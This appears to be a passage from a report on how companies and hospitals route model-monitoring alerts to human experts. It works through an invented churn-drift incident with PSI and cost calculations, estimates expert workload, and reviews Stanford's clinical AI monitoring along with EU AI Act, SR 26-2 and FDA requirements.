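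An inventory sorted by model would lead the shop's engineer to the head of customer retention, who may know nothing about young customers. So the shop also needs a list sorted by subject, such as customers under 25, prices or deliveries. Each entry should include a deputy and a deadline for replying, so that an alert doesn't go unanswered while someone is on holiday.

### From a judgement to an action

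The expert's answer should go into a form, because a phone call leaves no record for the next engineer. The form in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* covers a single output. A form about a change in customers would have to record the event, when it began, who it affects, how long it may last, what evidence the expert has, and how likely it is that customers with the same features now behave differently. Experts should be able to answer "I don't know", because otherwise they will guess.

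A rule then links the cause and its severity to an action. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue of these rules, with actions such as isolating a data source, restoring an earlier version, switching to a fallback model or repairing a pipeline. They point out that today's automatic responses are mostly predefined actions, taken without establishing the cause.

The catalogue can take the expert's uncertainty into account. Let p be the probability that the learned rule is wrong, L the loss if the company leaves a wrong model in use, and C the cost of a response that would prevent this loss. Acting is worthwhile if

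p · L > C, or p > C/L.

If a fallback costs $2,000 and a wrong model would lose the shop $10,000, the shop should use the fallback whenever the probability that the model is wrong is above 20%. A marketer who estimates that probability at 70% when it is actually 40% has made a large error but still leads the shop to the right decision.

Naveed and colleagues suggest that software should at first only recommend a response, then carry it out with a person's approval, and finally act alone once its choices have proved correct. They want each response to be reversible and to leave an explanation and an audit record. They do not say how many correct choices are enough. If the software has made n independent recommendations without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Thirty correct recommendations in a row are therefore compatible with an error rate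 as high as 10%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. For a pipeline fault that occurs every week, the software could reach 30 in about seven months. For a rival's campaign that occurs twice a year, it would need 15 years, so a person will have to keep approving that response.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) discusses a length-of-stay model whose clinical owners could stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. Joyce and colleagues want health systems to plan how to pause, change or retire a tool in an emergency, and how to escalate serious events to senior leaders.

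*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts for AI the meetings at which doctors review deaths and complications. It recommends a standing review group that is independent of the AI's developers and vendors and reports to the hospital's patient safety committee. The group could assign corrective actions to clinical staff, IT staff and vendors, and track them. The paper also recommends a fixed threshold for informing leaders or regulators. Such a group is too slow to respond to new alerts, but it can find out why an earlier alert went unanswered.

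### Checking the result and updating the monitor

Closing an alert does not prove that the response worked. Naveed and colleagues list what a company should measure afterwards: whether the problem went away, whether it came back, how long recovery took, how often the response was inappropriate and whether the response caused trouble elsewhere. They also want studies of monitoring to report human effort. Few such figures exist. They mention that Sentry, a vendor, reports 20–30% faster incident resolution among users at Anthropic, but a vendor's claim is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

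Finally, the engineer updates the monitor. Naveed and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds based on confirmed alerts, dismissed alerts and a sample of cases that triggered no alert. Without that sample, each dismissed alert would move the thresholds in the same direction. They also recommend testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately introduced faults.

The table shows how far existing tools cover these steps. Arize, Evidently AI, Fiddler and Dynatrace are monitoring products, dbt manages data pipelines, and MLflow tracks models.

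| Step | Existing support | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert with its context | Evidently AI and Arize detect drift, and dbt shows which tables feed which others | Add business events |
| Find the right expert | On-call software reaches the engineer on duty, and Fiddler and Dynatrace help trace some faults | Know which marketer or clinician to ask |
| Record the judgement | PACS-AI stores clinicians' verdicts on single images | Explain a change in a whole population |
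| Choose an action | Guardrails AI blocks unacceptable output, and some pipelines retrain automatically | Match the action to the cause |
| Approve it | Ticketing systems can record approvals | Decide who has the authority |
| Check that it worked | Performance monitors compare predictions with outcomes | Set up a fair comparison and wait for labels |
| Update the monitor | MLflow stores earlier versions of a model | Revise or retire old thresholds and reference data |

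### A constructed incident

The following incident is invented. A shop has 10,000 customers, 3,000 of them under 25. A rival starts a campaign aimed at young people on day 0. The shop's software compares page visits with the reference data once a week, using the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) · ln(a_i/e_i),

where e_i is the share of reference customers in group i and a_i is the share of current customers. On day 7, the figures for customers under 25 are as follows.

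| Weekly visits | Reference | Current | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 15% | 35% | 0.169 |
| 3–5 | 35% | 40% | 0.007 |
| 6 or more | 50% | 25% | 0.173 |

The total is 0.35, above the threshold of 0.25, so the software raises an alert. Older customers visit as often as before. If 50%, 35% and 15% of them fall into the three groups, the index for all customers together is only about 0.04. The shop notices the change only because somebody decided to monitor young customers separately.

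The on-call engineer compares the page-visit table with the web server's own logs. They match, so the fall is real. The engineer finds the marketer for customers under 25 on the shop's subject list and asks what has changed for this group in the past week, without suggesting a cause. The next day, the marketer enters the rival's campaign in the form and attaches an advertisement. The marketer expects the campaign to last for months and gives a 70% probability that young customers with the same habits are now more likely to leave.

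For a lasting outside event that affects one group, the catalogue recommends a fallback for that group and retraining once outcomes are available. The fallback sends a discount to every customer under 25 whose visits have halved, regardless of the model's prediction. It costs $2,000 and could prevent a $10,000 loss, so the 70% probability is well above the break-even point of 20%. The head of customer retention, who controls the discount budget, approves it on day 9. The engineer leaves 500 randomly chosen young customers on the old procedure to check the result.

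The shop counts a customer as lost after 30 days without a visit. On day 46, a data scientist finds that 140 of the 500 customers (28%) have left, compared with 525 of the 2,500 (21%) on the fallback. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11, so the fallback very probably helped. The model had predicted that 12% of the 500 would leave, which confirms that its rule was wrong for them. If the marketer had been mistaken, about 12% would have left, and the shop would have wasted $2,000.

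A retrained model replaces the fallback on day 50. The engineer then sets new reference data for young customers, so that the same change doesn't raise an alert every week, and saves the campaign and its observed effects as a scenario.

| Day | Work | Person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Check the data and write to the marketer | On-call engineer | 45 minutes |
| 8 | Fill in the form | Marketer | 15 minutes |
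| 9 | Approve the fallback | Head of customer retention | 15 minutes |
| 9 | Switch it on and set up the comparison | On-call engineer | 1 hour |
| 46 | Compare outcomes | Data scientist | 3 hours |
| 47–50 | Retrain and test the model | Data scientist | 6 hours |
| 51 | Update the monitor | On-call engineer | 1 hour |

The marketer contributes 15 minutes of the more than 12 hours of work. The fallback comes nine days after the campaign starts, and seven of those days pass before the alert. In this company, a daily test might save more time than a faster approval, although it would also raise more false alarms.

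### How many expert hours this takes

A quarter of an hour for one incident is no burden, but a company with many models could have thousands of alerts. The experts' weekly hours are

H = A · s · m/60,

where A is the number of alerts a week, s the share that reaches an expert and m the minutes each one takes.

Alerts about patients provide a rough lower figure for m. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* cites data showing that staff resolved 52% of cancer patients' symptom alerts in under 5 minutes and 36% in 5 to 10 minutes. If these groups averaged 3 and 7.5 minutes and the rest averaged 20, the mean would be about 7 minutes. Assessing a symptom is a more familiar task for a nurse than explaining a drift alert is for a marketer, so the table also shows the hours needed at 15 minutes per alert.

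If each of the 200 models at the company, with 50 features per model, undergoes a real change once every ten weeks, and each change causes one alert, there are 20 real alerts a week. The number of false alarms depends on how the tests are run. Testing every feature five days a week at a significance level of 0.05 would produce 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false alarms a day. A correction that limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% per model in each round of tests would reduce this to 10 a day.

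| How the company monitors | Alerts an expert sees each week | Hours at 7 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature daily, without correction | 2,520 | 294 | 630 |
| Only one alert in ten matters | 200 | 23 | 50 |
| Daily, with correction | 70 | 8 | 18 |
| Weekly, with correction | 30 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Weekly, and engineers resolve half without an expert | 15 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The second row matches the experience of an engineer who told Shankar and colleagues that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. The same experts could be overwhelmed or hardly notice the work, depending mainly on how the engineers set up the tests.

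These figures don't count repeated alerts. A lasting change raises an alert in every round of tests until somebody updates the reference data. With daily tests, 20 changes could cause 100 alerts in the first week instead of 20, which would more than double the load in the third row. Combining alerts that share a cause would help, and Naveed and colleagues list this among the open problems. It would help most on the morning after a rival's campaign begins, when 40 models that use page visits might all raise an alert and one answer from the marketer would cover them.

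Recording knowledge in advance also takes time. If the company keeps ten scenarios for each model and an expert spends 10 minutes a year reviewing each scenario, the 2,000 scenarios take about 333 hours a year, or 6.4 hours a week. Answering 30 alerts as they arise takes 7.5 hours, so the scenarios would save expert time only if they resolved most of the alerts.

### Two programmes in hospitals

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care to check whether a system runs properly, produces accurate output and benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measurement changes and what that person should do. Under some plans, the system can be retired.

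In the talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025) explained how this works for ChatEHR, a language-model system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. More than 4,000 clinicians had used it. In one application, the model reads a patient's notes and recommends for or against an appointment with a specialist, citing evidence from the record. A clinician decides whether to agree, and the hospital stores that decision in the patient's record. If clinicians disagree more often over time, the data science team looks for the reason, such as a change in how doctors write their notes, and repairs the application.

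This design collects expert judgements from work clinicians already do. Asked what human checks cost, Keyes gave no figure but said of a clinician's hourly rate for labelling, "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". The design saves money but is less accurate, because clinicians see the model's recommendation before they decide, and automation bias could keep agreement high while the model gets worse.

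Stanford also monitors unsupported claims. Software splits each answer into separate claims and uses a language model to check each one against the patient's notes, which gives an estimated rate of unsupported claims. In the report for one August, GPT-4o mini had a much higher rate than the other models in use, so the team recommended replacing it. Keyes did not report how many errors the replacement prevented.

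Outside suppliers can change or withdraw a language model, so Stanford keeps sets of test cases that clinicians have already judged. A set might contain 100 patients, which is enough to show that a new model is much worse, but not that it is 2 points worse.

The other programme concerns a language-model agent built into a hospital's record system. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, the agent's median score for clinical quality rose by about 11 percentage points over seven versions. The team also cut the cost of running the model by 20–30% without a measurable loss of quality, though this figure excludes the time clinicians spend giving feedback. The results describe steady improvement, so they do not show how fast the team would recover from a sudden failure.

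Other hospitals document parts of the process. In *IMPACC Monitoring*, the University of California, San Francisco, describes how it used a quick consensus procedure to choose measures for its whole health system, starting with software that drafts clinical notes. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes dashboards with a page for each model, intended for staff across the organisation who must respond when a model deteriorates.

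Cost may limit how widely such programmes spread. Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources, and IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Even among the US hospitals that monitored their AI systems in 2024, most lacked continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

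### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The articles in the table apply to high-risk systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
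| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if it may pose a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

A model that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, but one that detects financial fraud is explicitly excepted. The shop's churn model would not normally be high-risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore check the current text for its date.

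Article 26 comes closest to requiring the arrangements in this section, because it calls for overseers to have both competence and authority. But it does not specify how many cases an overseer should check, how to record a judgement or what to do when two experts disagree. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes ways to put Article 72 into practice, including tracking how often physicians override the algorithm. It advises providers and deployers to divide the monitoring work explicitly in their contracts and governance arrangements.

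On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes "effective challenge" by experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.

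That would suit a senior fraud analyst as well as a statistician, but the guidance does not specify which kind of knowledge a bank needs for which question. It says a monitoring plan "may" include procedures for responding to problems. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes simple rules without a statistical basis, so it may cover a bank's model but not the fallback that replaces it.

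In the United States, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, including some tools that support clinical decisions. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside its authority. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes the agency's final guidance on predetermined change control plans. With such a plan, a device manufacturer can state in its application which changes it intends to make to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. The manufacturer can prepare its response this way, but a hospital still has to decide which clinician should report a problem and who may switch the device off.

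In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, and that many of these systems run with limited means of checking their performance. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.

NIST's report on monitoring deployed systems imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues compiled it from 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their list of unsettled questions includes who should monitor a system, how often, how to limit the burden on users, and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks.
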